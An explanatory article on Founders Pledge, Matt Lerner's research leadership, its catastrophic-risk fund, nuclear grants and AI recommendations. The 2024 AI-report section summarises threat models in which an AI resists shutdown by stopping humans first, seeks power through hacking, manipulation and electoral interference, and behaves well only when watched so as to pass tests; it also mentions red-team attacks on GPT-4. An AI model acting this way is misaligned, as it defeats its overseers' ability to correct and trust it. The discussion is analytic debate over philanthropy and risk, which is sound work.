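# Matt Lerner and Founders Pledge's recommendations on global catastrophic risk and AI

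## Founders Pledge, Matt Lerner's role and how recommendations are made

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that asks technology entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity and advises them on where to give it. It grew out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, in 2015 and operates through registered nonprofits in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. By April 2025 it had more than 2,050 members in over 45 countries, who had pledged more than $11.5 billion and donated over $1.5 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*. Its research covers global health, animal welfare, climate change and global catastrophic risk (GCR). GCR is the risk of an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Matt Lerner has headed the research team since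 July 2021.

Many members sign the pledge before they have much to give, promising a percentage of whatever they personally earn if they sell their shares in a company. The minimum is 5% and the average is over 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. A founder who is already rich can promise a fixed sum instead. The pledge is legally binding, but it lapses if the company fails or the founder never makes money from the shares. Members can give to any nonprofit in the world, including their own, but gifts to political parties and candidates do not count. The researchers can recommend where the $11.5 billion should go, but members don't have to follow their recommendations.

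### From research to grants

Founders Pledge's research guides donations in three ways. A recommendation is a published judgement that an organisation is a high-impact place to give, and anyone can act on it. At the end of 2024 there were 96 live recommendations, and the recommended organisations could together make good use of about $2.5 billion, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). An advised grant is a donation that a donor makes on Founders Pledge's advice, typically from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that the donor pays into now and directs to charities later. Donors to a pooled fund let its managers decide where the money goes. Founders Pledge opened pooled funds for global health and for climate in 2020, according to a page on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to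 use evidence to do the most good). It added the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for decades or longer, in 2021 and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) in 2022.

Lerner has written on the forum that advising accounts for most of the money Founders Pledge moves, that the grants are mostly not public, and that members also support many organisations regardless of what his team recommends. He added that some grants shown on the funds' web pages never passed through the funds, because the managers had only advised on them. He would like the funds to grow because managers with money in hand can do more active grantmaking, in which they help design a project and find a team for it instead of choosing among applications.

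In 2024 Founders Pledge's donors sent more than $238 million to charity, of which more than $143 million, or roughly 60%, went to organisations it recommended. Over $85 million of the recommended money came through a single programme for ultra-wealthy donors, who work out with Founders Pledge which questions it should research. The trustees describe the organisation's key output as *additional* money, meaning money these charities would not have received otherwise. The $143 million includes all money granted to recommended organisations, so it is presumably larger than the additional amount.

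Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* puts 2025 contributions to the GCR Program, the organisation's wider work on these risks, at $10.8 million. That total includes gifts to the GCR Fund, gifts to the Patient Philanthropy Fund and donors' direct gifts to recommended organisations. The GCR Fund itself took in $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025). Treating the $10.8 million as the Fund's grantmaking that year would overstate it more than sixfold.

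### What Lerner does

Lerner trained as a quantitative social scientist and worked as a data scientist and journalist at the World Bank and *The Economist*, according to his Founders Pledge staff profile, *Matt Lerner*. His earlier research included large surveys of entrepreneurs in developing countries, a toolkit for measuring the returns to education and a graduate thesis on cash transfers.

As head of research, Lerner sits on the leadership team, and he once said his own team had 11 people. Founders Pledge later also listed him as a program lead. He explains the organisation's methods in public and answers its critics. Other people are named on most of the catastrophic risk work. Christian Ruhl managed the GCR Fund in its early years, as Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate* page shows, and his research led to one of the Fund's largest nuclear grants of 2025. Sammy Martin signed Founders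 Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). None of the six posts under Lerner's name on the forum has a title about AI. As head of research, he presumably has a say in what his team publishes, but it is hard to establish how much say he had in any one AI recommendation.

Lerner's clearest public statement of purpose is his introduction to a forum post of 9 July 2025 about ten of the organisation's biggest grants. Hannah Yang, who ran communications for the research team, wrote the main text. Lerner wanted to correct three beliefs he kept encountering, namely that Founders Pledge works only on climate, that its members' interests drive its choices, and that it does not move much money. Yang reports that it moved over $323 million to high-impact organisations in ten years. Lerner added that the organisation planned to roughly triple its giving to highly cost-effective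 opportunities over the next five years, and that this would require closer collaboration with the effective altruism community.

His denial about members' interests holds for the standard an organisation must meet to earn a recommendation, but less well for what the researchers choose to study. In an older comment, Lerner explained that Founders Pledge had historically sorted its recommendations into three "worldviews": longtermism (giving priority to the far future), people alive today, and animals. It did so because an adviser can persuade a donor to switch from rare diseases to malaria much more easily than to start caring about chickens. The researchers therefore ranked causes inside each worldview and, "for better or for worse", avoided ranking the worldviews against each other. He also noted that the team had no dedicated animal welfare researcher, partly because little money had moved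 in that area, though he was not sure which was cause and which was effect.

### "Best" giving and rough estimates

Lerner wrote that Founders Pledge had often discussed whether to help members give somewhat better within the causes they already liked, such as American education or the arts, and had decided against it. He called that kind of help "value drift", which would reduce the organisation's impact over time. He said the aim is to move money "to the best stuff, not to better stuff". Because Founders Pledge keeps worldviews separate, "best" has to mean best for a donor who already accepts a certain view of whose welfare counts, so recommending an AI safety group doesn't imply a finding that it does more good than malaria nets.

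In the same comment he gave an argument for the other side. Suppose one intervention saves a life for $1 million and is popular for reasons unrelated to its effectiveness, while another saves a life for $100,000. Neither is cost-effective by the standards of effective altruism. Now move $1 billion from the first to the second:

- at $1 million a life, $1 billion saves 1,000 lives;
- at $100,000 a life, it saves 10,000;
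- the move therefore saves 9,000 more.

The best global health charities save a life for around $5,000, so saving 9,000 lives would cost them about $45 million. If a campaign can shift the $1 billion for less than that, it competes with those charities, even though all the money it moves ends up somewhere mediocre. The argument depends on leverage, since each dollar of campaign spending has to move at least 22 others. Lerner doubted that such openings are easy to find. He suggested looking at jobs in government or at a large conventional foundation, fields where a lot of money goes to an ineffective intervention, research that would clearly change a decision, and some kinds of journalism. He found this line of thought promising but did not present it as Founders Pledge policy. He says on his forum profile that his comments are his own opinions unless he notes otherwise.

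Lerner has commented less on catastrophic risk itself. In one exchange about whether nuclear war could cause human extinction, he argued that the uncertainty was large enough to deserve attention, because wrongly ruling out an extinction risk on thin evidence could have very bad consequences. He also granted that there are strong arguments for ranking nuclear risk below other extinction risks.

### Giving What We Can's review of the health fund

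Lerner set out his views on evaluation most fully in late 2024, when he had to defend them. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective giving and recommends places to give, had begun to examine the evaluators whose advice it passed on. In *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024), it announced that it would not rely on the Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund. The fund's own standard is that a grant should do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The reviewers concluded that the fund's rough calculations did not robustly show that its grants met this standard. They were also worried about staffing. The senior researcher who ran the fund had just left, and they saw too little internal peer review to be confident that the fund would maintain its quality.

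The reviewers had looked closely at three grants. In the first, someone had typed an extra zero into an input, and the estimate fell from 42 times GiveDirectly to 12 times once Founders Pledge corrected it. The second estimate covered children above a certain age but used the death rate for all of childhood, which includes the first months of life, when most child deaths occur. The reviewers thought this overstated the benefit by about half, and their correction took the grant below the bar. The third estimate assumed a 35% chance that a new technology would spread widely. Founders Pledge later lowered this to 25% without explaining why, which took that grant below the bar too.

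Giving What We Can thought the fund might already match GiveWell, the charity evaluator it uses as its standard in global health, and it credited Founders Pledge with backing several young organisations before GiveWell did. It also said it was short of time, with an average of about ten researcher-days for each organisation it reviewed.

Lerner, replying as research director, called the review thorough and accepted that his team should make fewer errors, but he doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass a test built around GiveWell's habits. He wrote that the health fund is risk-neutral, meaning it values a one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives as highly as the certainty of saving a hundred. Spending many hours refining the estimate for a grant of $50,000 to $200,000 is therefore a poor use of time, he argued, because researchers could use those hours to find another grant with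 a large potential payoff. Founders Pledge has guidelines that limit the time spent on a grant according to what else the researcher could be doing. This will lead to some mistakes, which in his view are not in themselves evidence "of lack of rigor". Many of the fund's grants were urgent stopgaps for small organisations that might otherwise have closed or stalled, and GiveWell or other donors later also judged a good number of them favourably.

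He also described cost-effectiveness estimates as "indicative" for this fund, whereas at GiveWell they are often decisive. The team makes an estimate for nearly every grant, but considerations that are hard to quantify can tip the decision either way. He thought Giving What We Can had given these considerations too little weight.

The reviewers replied that they had no objection to rough estimates, provided that a grant still met the bar under cautious assumptions. They had checked three grants so that a single mistake would not decide the outcome. They also pointed out that the fund made a grant only if it estimated the grant to be more than ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. This last point is the hardest for Lerner's defence, because if a grant must pass a numerical threshold, the estimate is more than indicative, and a 50% error near the threshold can change the decision.

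Someone else in the discussion raised a statistical problem with quick estimates. If 100 possible grants are all worth about 10 units per dollar, and an evaluator's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 3, the 16 grants with the highest scores will appear to be worth 13 units or more purely by chance. Someone replied that this effect, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse, is real but shrinks when the grants differ widely in value, and that conservative inputs are meant to offset it. Lerner's appeal to the track record is a better answer, though the reviewers doubted that past successes would predict future ones under a new manager.

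All of this concerned the health fund. Giving What We Can did not examine the GCR Fund or any AI recommendation in that round. The GCR Fund had dropped off its recommended list for a separate reason, explained on its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page. Giving What We Can used to list the fund simply because Founders Pledge managed it. It then narrowed the list to programmes backed by evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on, and it had not yet investigated this one. Donors can still give to the GCR Fund through its platform.

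### AI recommendations before Lerner

Founders Pledge was already recommending AI organisations two years before Lerner took over. Its *Existential risk summary* (2019) said the chance of a global catastrophe this century was plausibly more than 1 in 100 and named biotechnology and advanced AI as the greatest threats. It argued that humans dominate the planet through a fairly slight advantage in intelligence, which they would give up by building more capable systems. Nobody knew how to align such systems with human interests, it said, and even the narrow AI of the time often did what its designers had specified instead of what they wanted. It added that a highly capable system might also make one state too powerful for any other to resist.

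Two of the report's five recommendations dealt with AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, does technical safety research and trains new researchers. It announced its recommendation on 12 June 2019 (CHAI, 2019). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, analyses policy on new technologies and security. The other three recommendations were two biosecurity programmes and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting.

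Founders Pledge acknowledged that it had drawn on the expertise and background research of current and former staff at Open Philanthropy, then the world's largest grantmaker on catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had also given Founders Pledge over $8.7 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum. The choices may have been good, but they are weak evidence that Founders Pledge had formed an independent view of the AI field.

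At a Founders Forum event in London after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the entrepreneur Erik Bergman put up $100,000 and let the audience vote on how to divide it among four of the recommended options. CHAI received the largest share, $43,280, and CSET received $17,910, according to Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the Future of Humanity*.

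## 2021 to 2023: a fund built around relations between great powers

In November 2021, Founders Pledge hired Christian Ruhl, a specialist in international relations, from Perry World House, a global affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania. He had run a research programme there on power, technology and the global order, and had written a master's dissertation on Cold War nuclear strategy. He launched the GCR Fund in October 2022, 60 years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Fund's introduction in Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report* opens with that crisis.

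Ruhl published *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* on 26 October. The Fund would work on war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, biological catastrophes and threats from new technologies. Under AI, Founders Pledge listed autonomous weapons and "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The Fund placed special emphasis on international stability. Ruhl called this a current specialty and expected the Fund to add other areas of expertise as it grew.

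### Why great powers

The emphasis came from earlier research by Founders Pledge. Its *Great power conflict report* defines great powers as states with global interests and the military strength to defend them, which in this century means the United States, China and potentially India and Russia. To estimate the chance of a major war, the researchers combined three models, weighting each by their confidence in it. One assumes that the historical rate of about two major wars a century continues. Another treats wars as random events that occur about once every two years, most of them small but a few of them thousands of times deadlier than average. The third assumes that the risk fell after the Second World War. Together, the models give about a one-in-three chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War over the next hundred years.

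The researchers then traced five routes from rivalry to a catastrophe that could end or permanently cripple civilisation:

- states stop cooperating, and a global problem they could have solved gets out of hand;
- a race for new technology ends in disaster;
- nuclear war breaks out;
- a totalitarian regime takes hold for good;
- a war leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster.

The researchers estimated the likelihood of each step along these routes and found that most of the risk came from failed cooperation and new technologies such as advanced AI, neither of which requires anyone to fire a missile. Their inputs were subjective and they had few other estimates to check them against, so the ranking mostly reflects their judgement.

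If rivalry contributes to all five routes, reducing it should help in several ways at once. A grant that makes two rivals slightly more willing to talk could lower the risk of nuclear war, make a joint response to a pandemic more likely and weaken the incentive to rush out unsafe AI, whereas a grant for better protective masks helps only with pandemics. In its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, Founders Pledge said its biggest concern was that a charity might not be able to affect the rivalry at all, because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside them have incentives to encourage it. It was also unsure how large some effects of competition are, and in some cases whether they raise or lower the risk.

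Backchannel diplomacy was the most concrete answer to that worry. In Track II talks, private citizens from rival states, such as scientists and businesspeople, meet to share information and discuss common problems. Track 1.5 talks also include some officials. Founders Pledge judged that such talks can help to settle disputes, especially when official channels are strained or cut off, and that donors had badly neglected them. Even in 2026, philanthropic funding for backchannel programmes involving the United States came to only $1 million to $4 million a year, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. At that scale one donor can keep a dialogue going, but it is much harder to show that the dialogue changed what a government did.

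### Donors with different views of the future

Lerner's team had kept its longtermist recommendations separate from those aimed at helping people alive today, but the GCR Fund was meant for donors with either priority. Founders Pledge argued that some work on catastrophic risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because a catastrophe would kill millions of people now living. It also argued that, in practice, longtermists would often choose the same work. Some grants would still fit one priority better than the other.

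Ruhl's worked example was an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would decide in advance how to handle dangerous encounters involving autonomous military systems. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. The agreement could benefit people alive today by making a clash between drones less likely to start a war. Longtermists would mainly value it as a possible starting point for later rules on far more powerful AI. That second benefit is less direct, because it depends on governments carrying over habits formed with drones to systems that may work quite differently and that companies, not armed forces, may control.

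Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* addresses that doubt by comparing the GCR Fund with the organization's long-term investment pool, the Patient Philanthropy Fund. It describes two imaginary startup founders who both worry about AI. Alex thinks military AI and transformative AI will use much the same methods, current safety research is promising, and US-Chinese agreements on narrow uses of AI will help to govern later systems. Alex gives 80% to the GCR Fund and 20% to the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Bo expects powerful AI to differ fundamentally from today's models, so current safety work may be worth little and a sudden breakthrough may require enormous sums at short notice. Bo gives 80% to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, but still gives 20% to the GCR Fund because a war between the United States and China would damage later cooperation.

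High expected investment returns favour waiting to give, as does the belief that the most dangerous period lies far ahead, while a strong preference for helping people alive today favours giving now. The Patient Philanthropy Fund pays out less than 1% of its assets each year. Its first small grant, in 2022, paid for a study of what would happen after a major funder left nuclear security. At the end of 2023, Founders Pledge valued the fund at £1,695,000, including investment gains. Founders Pledge calculated that if that year's 9% return continued, which it called optimistic, the fund would grow about 69-fold in 50 years, to roughly £118 million.

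Founders Pledge recommended that many donors split their money, though it conceded that splitting can mean doing less good in expectation. A donor who thinks the GCR Fund does even 2% more good in expectation should, on a strict calculation, give it everything. Founders Pledge replied that nobody can be confident of so small a difference. This reply works for Carol, another of its imaginary donors, who puts a 50% chance on the view that only existing people matter and divides her money equally. It works less well for someone unsure only about the facts. A small donor who wants the highest expected total should choose the fund with the higher estimate, even if that estimate is very uncertain. Lerner later defended the health fund on the same risk-neutral reasoning.

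### Four early grants

The four main grants of this period came to about $7.6 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Where the money came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | $1.86 million | 2022 | Probably not the GCR Fund, which planned its first allocations for 2023 |
| Pacific Forum | $200,000 | September 2023 | Advised grant |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | $3 million | October 2023 | Advised grant |
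| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $2.504 million | 2023 or January 2024 | Advised grant |

In these years Ruhl had far more influence as an adviser than as the manager of a pool of money. Outside donors paid for the three advised grants, according to the Fund's web page. The Berkeley grant dates from the year before the Fund was due to start allocating donations, according to Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, so it seems that none of the four came out of the pool. By Founders Pledge's count, the managers of all its funds together advised individuals on $6.5 million of giving in 2023. The grants to IBBIS and Pacific Forum would make up about half of that, or nearly nine-tenths with the Carnegie grant, if the total includes it.

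The lab at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only one of the four that worked much on AI, and it received about a quarter of the money. Yang explains that Founders Pledge gave it seed funding because armed forces were adopting AI and other new technologies faster than anyone was studying the effects. The lab later moved beyond military uses. Founders Pledge credits it with work on gaps in the governance of frontier AI models and, in early 2024, with the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI labs evaded US export controls on advanced chips. Such evidence is useful to anyone who hopes to govern AI by controlling hardware, but it could also worsen the rivalry between great powers that the GCR Fund was meant to reduce.

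In 2023, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, approached Founders Pledge with a proposal for IBBIS, an independent body to strengthen biosecurity practices around the world. Yang says the reason for the grant was the near-total lack of effective national oversight of risky biological research. IBBIS first worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers don't unknowingly send someone the parts of a dangerous pathogen, and later released a free screening tool. The case for this grant depends less on rivalry between states than on another argument that Founders Pledge used across its research. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, its guide for donors, argues that the worst pandemics are both disproportionately harmful and disproportionately neglected.

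The $200,000 for Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, supported its US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues. Two months earlier, Ruhl (2023) had written in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* that he knew of no other Track II dialogue that focused explicitly on strategic nuclear issues between the two countries. Losing the dialogues would have left nothing comparable, which is a good argument for the grant's counterfactual impact if no other donor would have funded them.

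### Limiting a nuclear war that has begun

Carnegie received the money for "Averting Armageddon", a three-year project on how to stop a nuclear conflict from escalating. Yang dates the commitment to 2023, while the Fund's page gives January 2024, perhaps because the money arrived then. She says Founders Pledge modelled the project on the findings of Ruhl's guide. In the guide, Ruhl thanked Lerner for "extensive feedback, edits and guidance".

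Ruhl combined published estimates to get roughly a 1% chance of nuclear war per year, but one expert's range ran from 0.1% to 10%, and specialists disagree about which policies would lower the risk. He thought donors could still rely on the fact that a war with thousands of warheads could be far more than a hundred times worse than one with a few dozen, because it might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide or bring down civilisation. So he argued that donors should try to minimise the expected damage from nuclear war, and should care about the number of warheads or the chance that someone uses one only insofar as they affect that damage. Most of the expected damage comes from wars that start large or grow large.

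This led Ruhl to "right of boom" work, which deals with what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off. It includes hotlines between enemies, plans for ending a war, civil defence and research on keeping a limited war limited. Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants and, even counting doubtful cases, found that such work had received at most one-thirtieth of nuclear funding. James Acton, co-director of Carnegie's nuclear policy programme, told him that even this seemed too high. Acton knew the field well, but Carnegie later received the largest grant that resulted from this argument.

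Ruhl suggested that this neglect might make a donation 30 times as effective, or more. That follows only under fairly strong assumptions. If each doubling of a field's budget brings the same benefit, an extra dollar does 30 times as much good in a field with a thirtieth of the money, but only if the two fields are equally important and equally tractable. Ruhl thought right-of-boom work was more important. Nobody knows whether it is as tractable. He acknowledged that neglect alone is no reason to fund something, and he went through the reasons other donors might have for staying away:

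- *A nuclear war can't be controlled once it starts.* Ruhl answered that nobody has tested this, and that the Cold War's near misses show why the world needs a plan in case deterrence fails.
- *Preparing for a limited war makes war look winnable, and so more likely.* He accepted that the concern was valid, but replied that wars can begin by accident, and that research on escalation could itself show how serious the danger is.
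- *Governments already do this work.* Parts of the US military do, but Ruhl found only pockets of interest. Acton argued that a government already thinking about a problem is easier to influence.

The second objection is the most serious for a donor because, if it is right, the grant does harm. Ruhl's answer supports careful research on escalation better than it supports a public campaign for civil defence.

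Ruhl preferred research and policy work partly because governments control the weapons and the budgets. His example was the programme that dismantled Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Two foundations spent perhaps $10 million on work that helped to prompt it, and the US government went on to spend over $5 billion. If the foundations deserve only 10% of the credit, each dollar they spent led to $50 of government spending, and each million led to the destruction of about 75 warheads. But Ruhl picked a famous success, and a fair estimate of leverage would also count the policy grants that changed nothing.

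His case grew stronger as nuclear funding fell. The *Great power conflict report* had found nuclear issues well funded compared with emerging technologies, but then the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder in the field, withdrew. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, that this would leave about $32 million a year. The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had meant to add about $10 million a year before FTX collapsed, as Benjamin Todd recounts in *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* (2024). Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors on catastrophic risk, was left with about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023, a fifth of the Carnegie grant.

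### Lerner on nuclear war and extinction

Rockwell (2023) asked in *Nuclear safety/security* why effective altruists did not give nuclear risk more priority. Nathan Young replied that nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, and that if even 1,000 to 10,000 people survived, the long-term future was "probably fine". In August 2023, Lerner argued for taking nuclear extinction risk seriously, objecting that people often assume Young's view without defending it. He wrote that losing 99.9999% of a species would ordinarily be a serious extinction risk, and that the evidence about human recovery was limited.

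Young cited an estimate that about 300 survivors could rebuild the species, and pointed out that humans are far more capable than other animals. Lerner argued only that nobody should assume either answer. He also recognized that an appeal to uncertainty could justify worrying about almost anything. He noted that nobody can prove bad zoning laws won't lead to extinction, but he would not treat them as an extinction risk. Nuclear war is different because it is one of the few things that could kill very large numbers of people.

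His argument does not show how much attention is enough, and Lerner accepted that reasonable people could rank other extinction risks higher. In the same discussion, Ruhl said he gave biological risks more weight. But Lerner added that a lower-ranked cause can still contain excellent grants, because a donor has to compare what the next dollar would do in each field. This is a better defence of the nuclear grants than the possibility of extinction, since it holds even if Young was right about the 300 survivors.

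## 2024: the AI report and the organisations recommended

Founders Pledge had mostly approached AI through war and diplomacy, but on 20 June 2024 it published a 140-page technical report on AI itself, with a shorter version for donors. Its author, Tom Barnes, had been a researcher there since September 2021 and had spent part of 2024 on secondment to the UK government as an AI policy expert. He wrote in the announcement, *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, that his main conclusion from the secondment was that governments are not prepared for the dangers advanced AI will soon pose. The announcement doesn't mention Lerner.

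### From a forecast to a request for money

Barnes expected general, highly capable AI within a couple of decades and thought it possible within a few years. When a reader asked what "advanced AI" meant, Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, replied that he was "somewhat loose with definitions" and meant effectively the same as transformative AI. This makes the forecast hard to score, because it is unclear exactly which system would fulfil it. AI has since advanced so quickly that the shorter timelines in his range now matter much more to a donor than the longer ones. For example, a think tank that needs ten years to build its influence is a poor choice for funding if the systems arrive in three.

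He then argued that such systems would upend the existing order and bring risks up to and including catastrophe. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes three possible risks. People could misuse AI, for example in a biological attack. AI could damage society as a whole by concentrating power and wealth to an extreme degree. A sufficiently advanced system could also disempower or even destroy humanity by accident, because it operated without concern for human priorities.

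Barnes didn't expect AI companies to prevent this. He compared them to chemical companies that pollute rivers and to large banks whose failure threatens the economy. A company keeps the profits from a powerful system while society bears the harm, which economists call a negative externality. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Even well-meaning companies would have less and less to spend on it.

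He also did not expect governments to step in. He described them as under-resourced, ill-equipped and vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulators. This premise is now partly out of date. By autumn 2026, a US executive order had set up a classified government assessment of frontier AI while keeping regulation voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One of the federation's projects aims to add independent assessment and published criteria, which suggests that the government's capacity has grown faster than outside scrutiny of its use.

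Barnes concluded that philanthropists "can and must" fill the gap. His premises give more support to the claim that they must than to the claim that they can. A think tank can fairly cheaply supply expertise that officials lack, but officials may ignore even excellent advice if companies have captured the regulator. Since most of the organisations he recommended supply expertise, the case for them is stronger where officials' ignorance is the main problem.

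### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the EA Forum on 24 June, raised three objections to this argument. The first concerned the comparison with polluters. An existential risk threatens AI developers as well as everyone else, so Barnett doubted that fully informed, rational developers would have an incentive to race dangerously. He thought the main problem was that nobody can easily predict the long-term effects of widespread AI use, and that developers may act unwisely out of ignorance. An externality calls for a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect, whereas ignorance calls for research into how AI is likely to develop.

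But developers who share a risk don't bear all of it. A developer who accepts a 1% chance of dying in return for an enormous fortune imposes the same chance on about eight billion people, an expected 80 million deaths. If a rival would build the system anyway, a developer who holds back also gives up the fortune without removing much of the danger. Barnett's point weakens the comparison with pollution, but developers can be both ignorant and badly motivated.

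His next objection was to the full report's claim that humans must align a powerful AI on the first try. They would have to specify the right objective *and* get the system to adopt it. If they failed, the AI would expect them to shut it down, so it would try to stop them first. Barnett considered several meanings of "first try":

- *The first general AI that anyone builds.* He expected the claim to be false in this sense, because the systems of 2024 were already fairly general and far too weak to overpower humanity. They were improving in steps, so developers would have many attempts and could learn from each.
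- *The decision to use AI widely, which society can't reverse.* He thought this might be true, but it is equally true of electricity and the internet, so it doesn't favour any particular AI policy.
- *The last system built before humans lose control.* In that case, he said, "last try" would be a better name.

Developers have since released several more generations of general AI without AI taking over the world, as Barnett expected. It is less clear that lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones, because a system that misbehaved only when it could get away with it might pass every earlier test.

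Barnett's remaining objection was that the full report's account of how an AI would pursue power left out trade, compromise and the courts. The report listed hacking, manipulation, electoral interference, siphoning money from financial markets and building dangerous technologies. He argued that people want resources too, and usually get them lawfully because that works better than theft. He saw the legal system as a compromise among agents with different goals, and thought it could adapt to smarter AIs as it might to genetically engineered humans. He also doubted that AIs would seek resources or try to preserve themselves unless developers had trained them to have open-ended goals.

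Law restrains people partly because nobody is strong enough to defy everyone else, but a very capable AI might be. Barnett's answer therefore depends on institutions improving about as fast as the AIs they govern. Even then, an AI or its owner could lawfully accumulate extreme wealth and power, which Founders Pledge also considers a danger.

Barnes's only reply in the discussion was the one about definitions, so he did not answer these objections there. A podcast with him from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, covered racing for about 19 minutes, including whether "the classic story" about it is true.

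### An organisation for each focus area

Barnes asked donors to pay special attention to global resilience, government capacity, coordination among the major players, and technical safety research. He named one organisation for each. Founders Pledge's *Research database* dates all four recommendations to before the report, the oldest by ten months. His research may well have been under way when the recommendations were made, but the published report organised a list that already existed.

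Barnes used **global resilience** to mean limiting the damage once prevention has failed. His examples were contingency plans for an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and infrastructure that makes such a system easier to shut down. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, works more broadly, advising the government on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how officials manage risk in general.

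Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (August 2023) argues that British policy matters abroad because the leading AI companies have offices in London, and Britain is a close ally of the United States and was about to host a global summit on AI safety. Founders Pledge says the centre (CLTR) contributed to a Ministry of Defence strategy that named AI as a potential extreme risk, to the 2023 biosecurity strategy, and to a decision to extend the national security risk assessment from two years ahead to five. CLTR had nine staff and wanted fifteen by 2025.

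Those policies are public, which makes this the best documented of the four cases. CLTR's effect on them is harder to establish, and Founders Pledge doesn't try to estimate it. Larger donors also supported the organisation. It had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million more. Within that limit, a £10,000 gift would bring CLTR £20,000, though the true gain depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with its half.

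**Government capacity.** The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) is a think tank that studies how law can govern AI. It looks for new regulatory tools, works out how leading proposals would operate in practice, draws lessons from the regulation of earlier technologies and advises lawmakers on drafting. It also trains lawyers. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* argues that legislators need this expertise to write rules that are precise and can survive a court challenge. Founders Pledge says that LawAI's trainees have moved into influential jobs and that the institute has advised policymakers nationally and internationally, but it names no person, job or law, so donors have to take the track record largely on trust.

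The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) tries to influence technology companies, governments, international bodies and other donors. It brings together rival factions in the AI debate, connects the major labs with safety researchers, commissions reports and recommends places to give. Founders Pledge believed no other organisation was trying to bring large mainstream donors into a better-coordinated AI funding system. In its own message, EIP cites a workshop for funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024.

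Lerner had discussed the same kind of leverage in connection with mediocre charities. If the workshop improved the use of 1% of $200 million, it would have redirected $2 million. But EIP's report of who came isn't evidence that any of them changed their plans. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes a separate grant, in which donors paid for four small pilot projects on attitudes to safety inside big technology companies. One was a feasibility study for a think tank aimed at AI labs, and another was meant to help Google understand the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

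**Technical safety.** FAR.AI studies how to make AI systems robust against errors and attacks, align them with human values and evaluate them. It also runs workshops and has brought Chinese and Western scientists together. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* treats safety as a public good, which private companies fund too little because they can't keep most of the benefit. Barnett disputed a similar externality argument, but FAR.AI's work is useful on his account too, because testing systems reduces ignorance about what they will do.

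Founders Pledge links to examples of FAR.AI's research. In one project, the researchers found weaknesses in superhuman Go programs, and in another they attacked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to expose its flaws. The Go result is especially relevant to safety because it shows that a system can outplay the best humans and still lose to someone who exploits a weakness. Founders Pledge also says FAR.AI influenced the direction of research at major labs, but it doesn't say which labs or how.

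None of the four write-ups contains a cost-effectiveness estimate. Founders Pledge may have made estimates internally, but donors cannot use what it published to compare FAR.AI with CLTR, or either with a health charity. Founders Pledge's older write-up, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, at least listed "major open questions", including the centre's short track record and uncertainty about how much of its funding gap other donors would fill. The four newer write-ups have no such list. Lerner's defence of rough estimates for the health fund doesn't apply here, because his critics in that case had numbers to check.

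### Later recommendations

Founders Pledge recommended the Horizon Institute for Public Service five days after the report came out. In November 2024 it added the Center for Responsible Innovation. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* says the center does policy research, builds coalitions and runs educational programmes to turn ideas about AI governance into policies that Congress can use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, presumably the center's sister organisation, says that Founders Pledge recommends it too. It is a nonprofit whose legal form allows it to lobby more than an ordinary charity can. One of its ten principles is maintaining America's lead in AI, which is in some tension with the GCR Fund's aim of reducing competition between great powers.

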